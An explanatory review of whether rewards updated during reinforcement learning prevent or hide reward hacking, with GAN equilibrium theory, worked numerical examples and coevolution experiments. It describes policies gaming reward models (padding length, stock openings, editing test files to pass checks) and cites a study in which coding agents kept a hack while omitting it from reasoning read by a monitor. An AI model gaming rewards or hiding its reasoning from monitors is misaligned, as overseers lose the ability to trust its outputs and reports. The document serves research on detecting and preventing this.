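# Whether rewards that co-evolve with the policy prevent reward hacking or only disguise it

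## What a co-evolving reward is and what is in dispute

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method late in a language model's training, after the model has learned from large amounts of text, to make its answers more helpful or accurate. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs from prompts.

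The reward is a proxy that rarely measures exactly what the developers want. In reward hacking, which is common under enough training pressure, the policy produces outputs that score higher on the proxy but are no better, or are worse. Developers usually freeze the reward before training begins. With a co-evolving reward, they keep updating it during training in response to what the policy currently produces. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents reward hacking or only hides it.

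### The training loop and its proxy

A common algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes the loop concrete. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$. In the simple form that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the algorithm computes

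$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Only differences inside the group count. A poor answer gains probability if its neighbours scored worse, and an answer that merely looks good to the scorer gains as much as one that is good. Many set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The charge grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

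A program can check an answer in mathematics or coding but not a story or a counselling reply, so for these developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward model $r$ to the choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $r$ then serves as the reward.

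*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, uses $r^*$ for the quality that developers want and $\tilde r$ for the proxy. It defines hacking as a systematic shift of probability toward outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives examples such as long answers with little substance, and answers that repeat the grading criteria ("I have ensured safety") without doing the work. When Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing policy on a reward model alone, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In their counselling task, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such opening does no harm, but the pattern is a problem because the policy has stopped responding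 to the person it is answering.

### A rising score and a falling measure

The usual sign of hacking is a pair of curves that part: the proxy score goes up while an outside measure, one on which neither the policy nor its reward was trained, goes down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this pattern its standard form. Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with six billion parameters stand in for the humans and called its verdicts the gold reward. With 100,000 comparisons labelled this way they fitted smaller proxy models, optimised policies against the proxies and watched both scores. The gold score climbed at first, peaked and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under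 reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy goes wrong as the distance $d$ grows. The peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so a larger $\beta$ brings it closer. Gao and colleagues called the decline after the peak overoptimisation. In their runs, a KL penalty held the policy at a shorter distance along the same curve, much as stopping early would have, but did not remove the decline.

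Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced this rise and fall with openly available models, and also with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. They trained five reward models, kept them frozen, and either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty where the models disagreed. When they added a small KL penalty, the decline disappeared. Updating the reward is therefore one remedy among several, and a fair test should compare it with a stronger baseline than a single frozen model. The rise and fall is no longer controversial, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes it as the starting point for theory.

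Baldo and colleagues look for the same sign, using a published benchmark instead of the gold model. They trained a counselling policy for 200 steps (one update each) against a frozen reward model. Its score on a test of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The story-writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing test. In both tasks the reward model's score rose steadily.

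### Why a frozen reward fails

A reward model learns from a collection of outputs, and its scores are meaningful for similar outputs. Training then shifts the policy toward different outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's data, the model will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) observed this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They fitted a simple classifier on eight features to separate expert answers from the policy's, then froze it and used its score as the reward. The classifier gave length a positive weight. The policy's mean answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), compared with 532 for the experts, and by the end the classifier ranked the policy's answers above the experts' more than nine times in ten.

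A faster version of this occurs in video generation. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-video generator against a frozen reward model that scores clips from the generator's internal representation of them. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while a standard score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28. The reward model initially scored generated clips slightly above real ones, and that gap roughly doubled. Su and colleagues call this process distributional escape. They attribute it less to the reward model's inaccuracy than to its lack of any supervision on the kinds of clips the generator ends up producing.

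If that is right, the reward model should be updated as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the reward model $k$ times, at equally spaced distances, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round, and they expected it to break down when the rounds become very short. The formula also implies that retraining offsets the damage that comes with distance but doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't reduce the errors that come from noise in the proxy.

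### Four ways to make the reward move

A **discriminator** is a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs. The reward is its estimate of how likely an output is to be a reference. Developers alternate between updating the policy and updating the discriminator on the policy's latest outputs. The references are the anchor, meaning a source of information that the policy's training cannot change. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses bug fixes and stories written by people, while Wiliński and colleagues use answers from a stronger language model. A discriminator measures how closely an output resembles the references, not whether it succeeds at the task. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot controllers from a teacher's recorded behaviour, makes this distinction explicitly. Damani and colleagues therefore multiply the discriminator's score by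 a correctness check, so that a wrong answer earns no reward even if it looks human-written.

**Adversarial critics.** An adversarial critic is rewarded for finding faults in the policy's outputs, or for arguing that they exist. It too trains on current outputs, so it can earn reward by finding new hacks as they appear. Wang and colleagues describe a related scheme called APO, in which a reward model and a language model train against each other in alternating rounds without needing new human labels each time. The anchor, if there is one, is whatever determines whether an alleged fault is real, such as a checked answer or a human verdict. Without an anchor, a critic can earn reward by arguing persuasively for faults that aren't real. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another safeguard, in a method called ECHO that updates its critic only when acting on the critic's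 advice improves the policy.

**Refreshed reward models and penalties.** The oldest approach is to collect new human comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them. The new labels are the anchor. Baldo and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Dynalize, which keeps a human-preference reward model frozen and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge model then checks every output against the current list and deducts half a point for each match. The human preference data behind the frozen model is the anchor, but the penalties rest only on the judgment of the model that writes them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) instead trains a model to write yes-or-no criteria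 suited to each fresh batch of answers, and its anchor is a set of answers already ranked from best to worst. A model trained this way handles all traffic for AI answers in WeChat Search, tens of millions of requests a day.

In **self-judging**, the policy, or a copy of it, scores its own outputs. In the purest version, updating the writer also updates the judge, and there is no anchor unless the developers add one. Wang and colleagues cite work on URPO in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that outside human preference data are still necessary. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification signal began putting stray non-English tokens into stories, but does not give a rate. Self-judging can still include an anchor. In DynamicRubric, copies of a single model can fill every role, according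 to its developers, provided the ranked answers are available.

### Three views of what updating does

Developers of co-trained discriminators mostly believe that updating the discriminator stops each hack as it emerges. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts fixed reward models, which it calls prone to hacking, with a discriminator that "continually adapts to the student's behavior". This mechanism is plausible because a hack is usually a repeated pattern that makes the policy's outputs differ from the references in a way a freshly trained discriminator can detect. The discriminator then scores those outputs lower, so the pattern no longer earns a high reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about an AI accompanist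 that had learned to repeat a few safe chords. The repetition satisfied the reward for harmony but was easy to tell from real music.

Wiliński and colleagues compared refitting their classifier during training with keeping it frozen. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens, and an outside judge model preferred them to the original model's answers in 85.8% of decided cases, against 58.1% with the frozen classifier. Most of this gap came from the classifier's use of length as a feature. With length removed, the figures were 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without. Refitting fixed a flaw that a careful designer could also have avoided, and the researchers say the risk of overoptimising a learned proxy remains.

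Repair also depends on how quickly the discriminator learns relative to the policy. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a discriminator updated only once per policy step falls behind and gives a noisy reward that is open to hacking. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it rejects everything the policy produces, and the policy loses its gradient because the scores no longer show which outputs are slightly better. Wu and colleagues update their discriminator only when the policy's recent discriminator reward passes a threshold.

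Wang and colleagues are far less confident. They argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up "converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". They reason that human aims have many dimensions and a score has only one, so outputs of very different worth, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same reward. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. Updating the evaluator changes which outputs tie, but the new evaluator also compresses many dimensions into one score. If its training signal comes from inside the same loop, nothing in that signal shows that the easier output is worse, and both models can settle on it. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call an extreme case of this collusion, in which two learners score well by making things easy for each other.

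Wang and colleagues' best evidence is an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught reward hacking well, but once its verdict became part of the reward, agents could learn to keep the hack and leave it out of their reasoning. This is a reason for caution about training against any evaluator. However, by the survey's account, only the policy adapted, so the experiment doesn't settle the disputed question of whether an evaluator that kept learning would have caught up. Wang and colleagues also list co-evolution among the remedies for hacking, provided that outside preference data or real adversarial competition constrains it, so they disagree with the builders of discriminators less than it first appears.

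That condition is the core of a third view, that the outcome depends on the anchor. *DynamicRubric* contains the neatest argument for it. Suppose the model that writes criteria earns reward for separating the current answers. If a share $\bar v_m$ of the answers passes criterion $m$, which has weight $w_m$, that reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

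If every pass became a fail and every fail a pass, each $\bar v_m$ would become $1-\bar v_m$ and the ranking of the answers would reverse, but the reward for separation would not change. Separation alone therefore cannot determine which answers are better, so the ranked answers are needed to supply the direction. In practice, leaving them out reduced accuracy only modestly. Average accuracy across six preference tests was 58.1% with both signals, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The starting model could probably already recognize good answers fairly well, and a short test on outputs from one unchanging policy would not reveal a slow drift.

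In one version of Su and colleagues' video experiment, the reward model kept updating but the generator had no anchor to keep it close to real videos. The motion score reached 84 at step 350 and collapsed to 17 by step 450, so updating alone did not prevent the collapse. The full method, which included the anchor, scored 87 at step 600. Su and colleagues say the two versions differed only in the generator's objective, which suggests that the reward model in the collapsing run was learning from real videos throughout. Anchoring the reward model to real videos may not be enough if that anchor never constrains the policy.

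### Prevented or disguised

These views make different predictions only if "prevented" and "disguised" are defined so that an experiment can check them. Hacking is prevented if a measure from outside the training loop does not fall even when training continues well past the point where a frozen reward goes wrong on the same task. Hacking is disguised if the training signals look healthy while an outside measure shows harm. The training signals are everything visible from inside the loop: the reward, the discriminator's accuracy, the length of the answers, the KL divergence, and the smoothness of the curves. Without the frozen-reward run for comparison, a good result may only mean that training stopped before the policy found a flaw in the reward.

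When Wiliński and colleagues refitted their classifier, its ability to rank experts above the policy settled at 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. This seemingly healthy signal could mean that the policy had come to write like the experts, or that it still differed from them in ways the eight features do not capture. Because the score is the same in both cases, the outside judge's verdict carries more weight than the stability of the run.

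*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a minimal example of the problem. A small language model must translate six digits into twelve by a given rule, but the verifier that assigns the reward checks only the last pair. A correct answer and a hack receive the same reward, so separate correctness labels immediately show whether a policy has learned the task or only how to satisfy the verifier, while a plot of the reward cannot.

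Few real tasks come with such labels, so researchers use other checks. Wu and colleagues brought in 12 expert musicians to play with their system. Damani and colleagues trained their story writer with one judge model and evaluated it mainly with a stronger one, using a different prompt. Wiliński and colleagues relied on a single judge model and acknowledge that some of their gain may reflect its preferences for style or length. If the outside judge misses the same faults as the reward, disguised hacking will look like prevented hacking. A fall in a sound outside measure is therefore strong evidence of harm, but a steady score rules out only the faults that the measure can detect.

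## What theory guarantees when policy and judge reach a balance

The theory of co-evolving rewards comes mostly from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which researchers developed to produce images. A GAN trains a discriminator against a generator, which turns random noise into an output. The generator corresponds to the policy, and real data corresponds to the reference outputs. The generator and discriminator are in balance, or equilibrium, when neither can improve its own score by changing alone.

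### The best discriminator and the balance point

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ among the references and $q(y)$ its probability under the policy. The discriminator gives each output a number $D(y)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that $y$ is a reference. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game as

$$\min_q \max_D V(D,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1-D(y))].$$

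The discriminator raises $V$ by scoring references near 1 and the policy's outputs near 0. The policy lowers $V$ by producing outputs that the discriminator scores highly.

To find the best discriminator, hold the policy fixed. Each output contributes $p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y))$, and an unrestricted discriminator can choose its value for each output separately. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

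$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

Suppose that 2% of reference counselling replies open with "Okay" and 60% of the policy's do. A discriminator based only on the opening would give those replies a score of $0.02/0.62$, or about 0.03. The reward for a habit therefore falls as the habit spreads, which is the formal version of the claim that updating the discriminator stops hacks.

Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. The policy therefore does best only at $q=p$, where $D^*$ equals $\tfrac12$ for every output. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that $q$ converges to $p$ if the discriminator reaches its optimum before each policy update and the updates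 are small changes to $q$ itself.

The theory guarantees only that the policy matches the reference data, so a policy at $q=p$ reproduces the references' faults as often as they occur in that data. In one coding task that Damani and colleagues used, a tenth of the demonstrations cheat by editing the test file. At an exact balance, the policy would also cheat in a tenth of its answers. Multiplying the reward by the training check would not help, because answers that edit the tests pass it. The measured cheating rate was about 1%, below the 10% expected at balance, which suggests that training had not settled there.

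At the balance point the reward is also constant. Every answer in a GRPO group scores $\tfrac12$, every advantage $A_i$ is zero, and the policy stops learning. The reward curve would look the same whether the references were excellent or mediocre. Before that point, the curve is hard to interpret because scores from different steps come from different discriminators. A policy can improve while its reward falls if the discriminator improves faster.

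A constant discriminator is also useless as a reward for training another policy. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way round this. It builds the discriminator from an explicit reward $R$ and the policy's own probabilities:

$$D(y) = \frac{\tfrac1Z e^{R(y)}}{\tfrac1Z e^{R(y)} + q(y)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When $D$ settles at $\tfrac12$, $q$ is proportional to $e^{R}$, so $R$ still ranks outputs. It ranks them by how common they are among the references, however, so it inherits the same faults.

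### Circling the balance point

In practice both sides take small steps, and neither waits for the other to reach its optimum. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, constructed a minimal example in which this prevents convergence. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator has one parameter, a slope $\psi$. It scores a number $x$ as $\psi x$, where a higher score means that $x$ looks more like a generated output. In the simplest version the generator lowers $\theta\psi$ and the discriminator raises it. If both update at once with step size $h$,

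$$\theta' = \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi' = \psi + h\theta.$$

The solution is $\theta=\psi=0$. Squaring and adding the two updates gives $\theta'^2+\psi'^2 = (1+h^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2)$, so with $h=0.1$ the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. Starting from $(1,0)$, the pair moves as follows.

| Step | $\theta$ | $\psi$ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
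| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.010 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.200 | 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.299 | 1.030 |
| 16 | −0.026 | 1.083 | 1.173 |
| 63 | 1.368 | −0.006 | 1.872 |

At step 16 the generator is almost exactly right, but the discriminator's slope is steep by then, so the next update carries the generator past the target to −0.134. After 63 steps the pair has circled the solution once and is further from it than at the start. Smaller steps slow this outward drift, but even with infinitely small steps the pair circles at a constant distance. If the two update alternately instead of simultaneously, they keep circling but no longer drift outward.

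Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to the discriminator, whose objective doesn't push its slope toward zero once the generator is right. They add a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the slope, which changes the discriminator's update to $\psi' = \psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi)$. With $h=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the two parameters spiral in toward the equilibrium, and their squared distance from it shrinks over the long run by a factor of about 0.91 per step. At $\gamma=2$ the rotation disappears. Adding random noise to the data also works with the usual logarithmic loss, but not in the linear version above, where the noise averages out.

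They extended the result to GANs in general, provided that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator can detect any departure from the data, learning rates are small, and training starts close enough to the solution. The theorem is local, so it doesn't show that training will reach the solution from farther away. The penalty helps training reach the balance point but does not make that point any better.

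Failure to converge can also be hard to notice. Mescheder and colleagues knew of no measure that reliably detects non-convergence in high dimensions, so they first tested their methods on two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance to the true distribution. Language is a far larger space than any of their examples.

### What a limited discriminator leaves free

The results above for $q=p$ assume the discriminator can be any function, but a real discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, $N$. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, examined what such a network can enforce. They measured the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any network in the discriminator's class can give them.

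Suppose the generator memorises a random sample of real data and outputs only that sample. If the sample is large enough, every discriminator in the class gives it nearly the same average score as the full data. Arora and colleagues showed that about $N/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the gap below $\varepsilon$ for all discriminators at once. The discriminator can then barely distinguish the generator's output from real data, even though the output covers only a small part of that data. Showing the discriminator more real examples does not help, because it is limited by its capacity.

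For a discriminator with a billion parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $N/\varepsilon^2$ is a hundred billion, far more outputs than a typical training run produces. So the theorem shows that diversity isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't imply a noticeable collapse. Every memorised output is also a genuine reference, so the failure reduces coverage without making any individual output worse.

An unlimited discriminator has the opposite problem. It can memorize a finite set of references and reject any new output, however good. Arora and colleagues note that the JSD between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite sample drawn from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. Under such a discriminator, a policy that copied the stored references would score better than one that had learned the true distribution.

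They also proved that a moderately sized mixture of generators can always reduce a limited discriminator to near-chance accuracy, provided that each generator can produce any single point. Discriminator accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that $q$ is close to $p$. A balance also does not always exist between a single generator and a single discriminator, because each fixed choice may have a winning reply, as in rock-paper-scissors.

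Parameter counts say how much a discriminator can separate but not which differences it misses. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, answered that for discriminators that compute a weighted sum of chosen features $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n$. Under mild conditions, the distributions that satisfy such a discriminator are exactly those with

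$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\psi_i] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\psi_i] \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Only the averages of the features have to match. Wiliński and colleagues gave their classifier eight features plus their squares and pairwise products, for a total of 44 quantities. Any policy whose answers match the experts' averages on all 44 therefore leaves the best such classifier at chance, whatever else those answers contain. The related paper *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) follows training step by step for a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. Such a discriminator can identify only the data's overall second moment (roughly, its spread in each direction). When the generator underestimates that quantity, training can settle at an equilibrium where the generator has only partly recovered the data's structure.

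#### A worked case with tone and truth

Suppose each answer is either confident or hedged, and either true or false. Among the reference answers, 70% are confident, and 90% of both the confident and the hedged ones are true. The discriminator receives only the tone.

If the policy is confident 90% of the time, the best discriminator scores confident answers at $0.7/1.6 = 0.44$ and hedged ones at $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. Because hedging scores higher, the policy moves back toward 70%. This is the self-correction that supporters of updating describe, and it works for tone.

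If the policy is confident exactly 70% of the time, both tones score $\tfrac12$ whatever its truth rate. The discriminator can then do no better than guess, and the policy gains nothing by changing, so every truth rate from 0 to 100% is a balance. If the truth rate slips from 90% to 80%, the reward does not push it back up or further down.

A small reward from another source is then enough to move it. Suppose another part of the reward, perhaps from a judge model that scores simple explanations higher, adds 0.02 to confident false answers. Suppose also that the prompt determines the tone, so the policy can change only the truth of its answers. Among confident answers, false ones now receive a reward of 0.52 and true ones 0.50. Under a simple update rule that multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\text{reward}}$ and rescales, the odds of a false answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.02}$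 per step. The odds start at 1 to 9, are even after about 110 steps and reach 9 to 1 after about 220. By then, the policy's overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 34%. Throughout, the discriminator's score stays at $\tfrac12$ and its accuracy at 50%, however often the developers refit it.

If the policy can also choose its tone, the bonus slightly favors confident answers, and the discriminator lowers its score for them in response. At equilibrium, about 71.7% of answers are confident, and all of those are false. The discriminator's score for confident answers has fallen from 0.500 to 0.494, a change too small to notice in a training log.

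This is the simplest form of disguised hacking, and it can happen even when the policy and the discriminator are both at their optimum. The problem is the choice of what the discriminator receives, which developers often restrict deliberately. Damani and colleagues gave their story discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone, because one that read the full text relied on length and made training unstable. This kind of restriction is safe only if something else checks what it leaves out. In the tone example, a reliable truth check that set the reward for false answers to zero would remove the problem.

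### When the discriminator wins

A discriminator can also be too accurate for the generator to learn from. Real and generated images each occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible images, and two thin slices rarely overlap much. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that in this case a perfect discriminator exists and its score is flat around almost every real or generated image. The generator learns from how small changes to its output alter the score, so a flat score gives it no direction in which to improve.

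The same holds approximately for a nearly perfect discriminator. If it differs from the perfect one by less than $\epsilon$ in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ in size, where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. With $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about 1% of $M$. The JSD doesn't help, because it stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close the two slices are.

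Arjovsky and Bottou checked this by training an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing it, and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against a generator whose images already looked good. After 4,000 updates the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers must choose between an inaccurate discriminator and a vanishing gradient.

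Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that the problem arises early in training, when the generator is poor, and proposed that the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, which gives larger gradients. However, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with the best discriminator, each step then follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$. The JSD term has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. The KL term penalises unrealistic outputs heavily but barely penalises missing varieties, which fits the common observation that GANs produce good images with too little variety. When Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the discriminator's errors as random noise, the updates had infinite variance.

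These theorems do not apply directly to language models. GRPO uses differences between the scores of sampled answers, not the discriminator's slope, so the signal disappears only when those scores are nearly equal, as when a dominant discriminator gives two answers 0.001 and 0.002. Some versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which restores the signal but also magnifies the discriminator's errors. Damani and colleagues omit that division. Wiliński and colleagues use $\log D$ as the reward, so doubling $D$ raises the reward by the same amount at 0.001 as at 0.25.

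### The discriminator's probability as the reward

The reward can be any increasing function of $D$, and the choice affects what the policy is optimising. Damani and colleagues worked this out for four functions, assuming the best discriminator. For $D$ itself, the policy's average reward is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14\,\Delta(p,q), \qquad \Delta(p,q) = \sum_y \frac{(p(y)-q(y))^2}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

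$\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. Average reward therefore lies between 0 and $\tfrac12$ and is highest when $q=p$. In the tone example, a policy that is confident 90% of the time has $\Delta = 0.125$ and an average reward of 0.469.

| Reward | Range for one output | Average with the best discriminator |
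|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0 to 1 | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\Delta(p,q)$ |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0 to infinity | $\log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)$ |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0 to infinity | 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance |
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | unbounded both ways | $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ |

They chose $D$ for two reasons. First, their method multiplies this reward by a correctness check, so a reward that can be negative would sometimes punish the policy for being right, which rules out the last row. Second, unbounded rewards let a few outputs dominate an update. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this problem with $-\log(1-D)$, the standard reward in an earlier method for imitating experts. This reward climbs steeply as $D$ approaches 1 and makes learning unstable. A later method called CREDO clips it, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations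 with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also clips its rewards to a fixed range.

This result gives the average reward after the discriminator has adapted to the policy, but the discriminator stays fixed during a policy update. The update therefore weights each output by $D^*(y)$, whereas the gradient of $\tfrac12-\tfrac14\Delta$ would weight it by $D^*(y)^2$. This difference does not arise in the original game, because both sides share one objective and the discriminator is already at its maximum. Both weightings favour outputs that the policy produces too rarely, and both are constant only at $q=p$, so the balance point is the same, but the policy does not follow the gradient of $\Delta$ exactly. A bounded reward makes updates steadier but does not constrain features that the discriminator never receives.

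### What language-model training does differently

Developers deliberately keep the discriminator away from its optimum. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a policy whose only task reward is a co-trained judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be a reference. They skip the judge's updates when its recent accuracy is too high. Both groups do this to preserve a useful signal, but the convergence proof assumes an optimal discriminator.

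Any discriminator $D$ worse than the optimal $D^*$ gives a $V(D,q)$ lower than $V(D^*,q)$, so the policy is minimising a lower bound on the divergence. As *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out, lowering a lower bound guarantees nothing about the quantity it bounds. The policy can improve its score by exploiting the discriminator's errors while its outputs move further from the references. This is reward hacking against a changing reward, and only the discriminator's next updates can correct it.

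A KL penalty moves the balance point. At $q=p$ the discriminator's reward is flat, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward its starting model, so training settles somewhere between $p$ and that model unless the two coincide. Wiliński et al. and Bou et al. both use such a penalty, while Damani et al. use a weak one for stories and none for code.

Replay also changes the discriminator's target. To stop the discriminator from forgetting old hacks, Damani and colleagues draw half of its policy examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all outputs since training began. The best discriminator is then $p/(p+\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the mixture of old and new outputs. Suppose a habit appears in 2% of the references and 2% of the policy's current outputs, but in 30% of the mixture. The discriminator scores it $0.02/0.32$, about 0.06, instead of the theoretical 0.5. The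 policy will then avoid a habit that it already had at the right rate. This may be worthwhile as protection against cycling, but training no longer moves toward the balance described in the theorem.

The proofs also assume that training can adjust $q$ freely, one output at a time, but real training adjusts a network's parameters, and each change affects many outputs together. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap and relied on the good performance of neural networks in practice. The theory also assumes that $p$ is a distribution of good answers for each prompt, but Damani and colleagues have only one human reference per prompt. Their discriminator must infer from other prompts how much variety is normal.

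Finally, the discriminator often receives only part of what the policy writes. Bou and colleagues show their judge only the final answer, and Damani and colleagues remove the reasoning in their coding tasks. Even a perfect balance would then constrain only the answers. As with truth in the tone example, any style of reasoning that produced the same answers would earn the same reward.

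## Cycling and loss of gradient in coevolution experiments

Researchers working with coevolutionary algorithms encountered two of the failures in this theory, circling without improvement and an opponent too strong to learn from, long before anyone trained a language model against a discriminator. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate in a population, copies the better ones with small random mutations, and repeats. In a coevolutionary algorithm, the score comes only from contests against other candidates, which are also evolving. Many systems have two populations: hosts, which are the solutions the researchers want, and parasites, which are tests that score by defeating hosts. The hosts correspond to the policy and the parasites to an adversarial critic.

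Coevolution was meant to create an arms race in which tests and solutions force each other to improve. Danny Hillis had the first success with it in 1990, using sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) recounts that Hillis first evolved networks for 16 items against randomly generated lists, and the best used 64 comparisons. After a few generations most networks could sort most of the lists, so the tests no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones. Hillis then evolved the lists as well, rewarding those that networks failed to sort, and got this down to 61 comparisons, one more than the best network known.

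Sorting suits this method unusually well. Neither population can change whether a list is in order, so the contests have a fixed standard. Hillis could also measure progress outside the contests by running the best network of each generation on every possible list, an exhaustive test that few other problems allow.

### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed a task in which each player's true quality is known. In the basic version, each player is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The algorithm receives only the results of contests, as it would in a real application, but the researchers can also see the numbers. They could therefore compare a player's perceived performance, which is its success against current opponents, with its performance on an external metric.

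*Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble's lecture notes from the University of Leeds, summarises an experiment with two populations of 25 players each. When each player faced 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum, but when each faced only one, the populations periodically lost contact with each other and stopped improving. A single contest gives little information about a player because every winner gets the same score, whereas 15 contests can rank the players finely.

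Problems are hard to detect from perceived performance. Every win for one population is a loss for the other, so two evenly matched populations each win about half their contests whether their numbers are near 20 or near 90. Cartlidge argues more generally that a graph of such scores over time is uninformative. The scores at different steps measure success against different opponents, as with a discriminator's reward curve.

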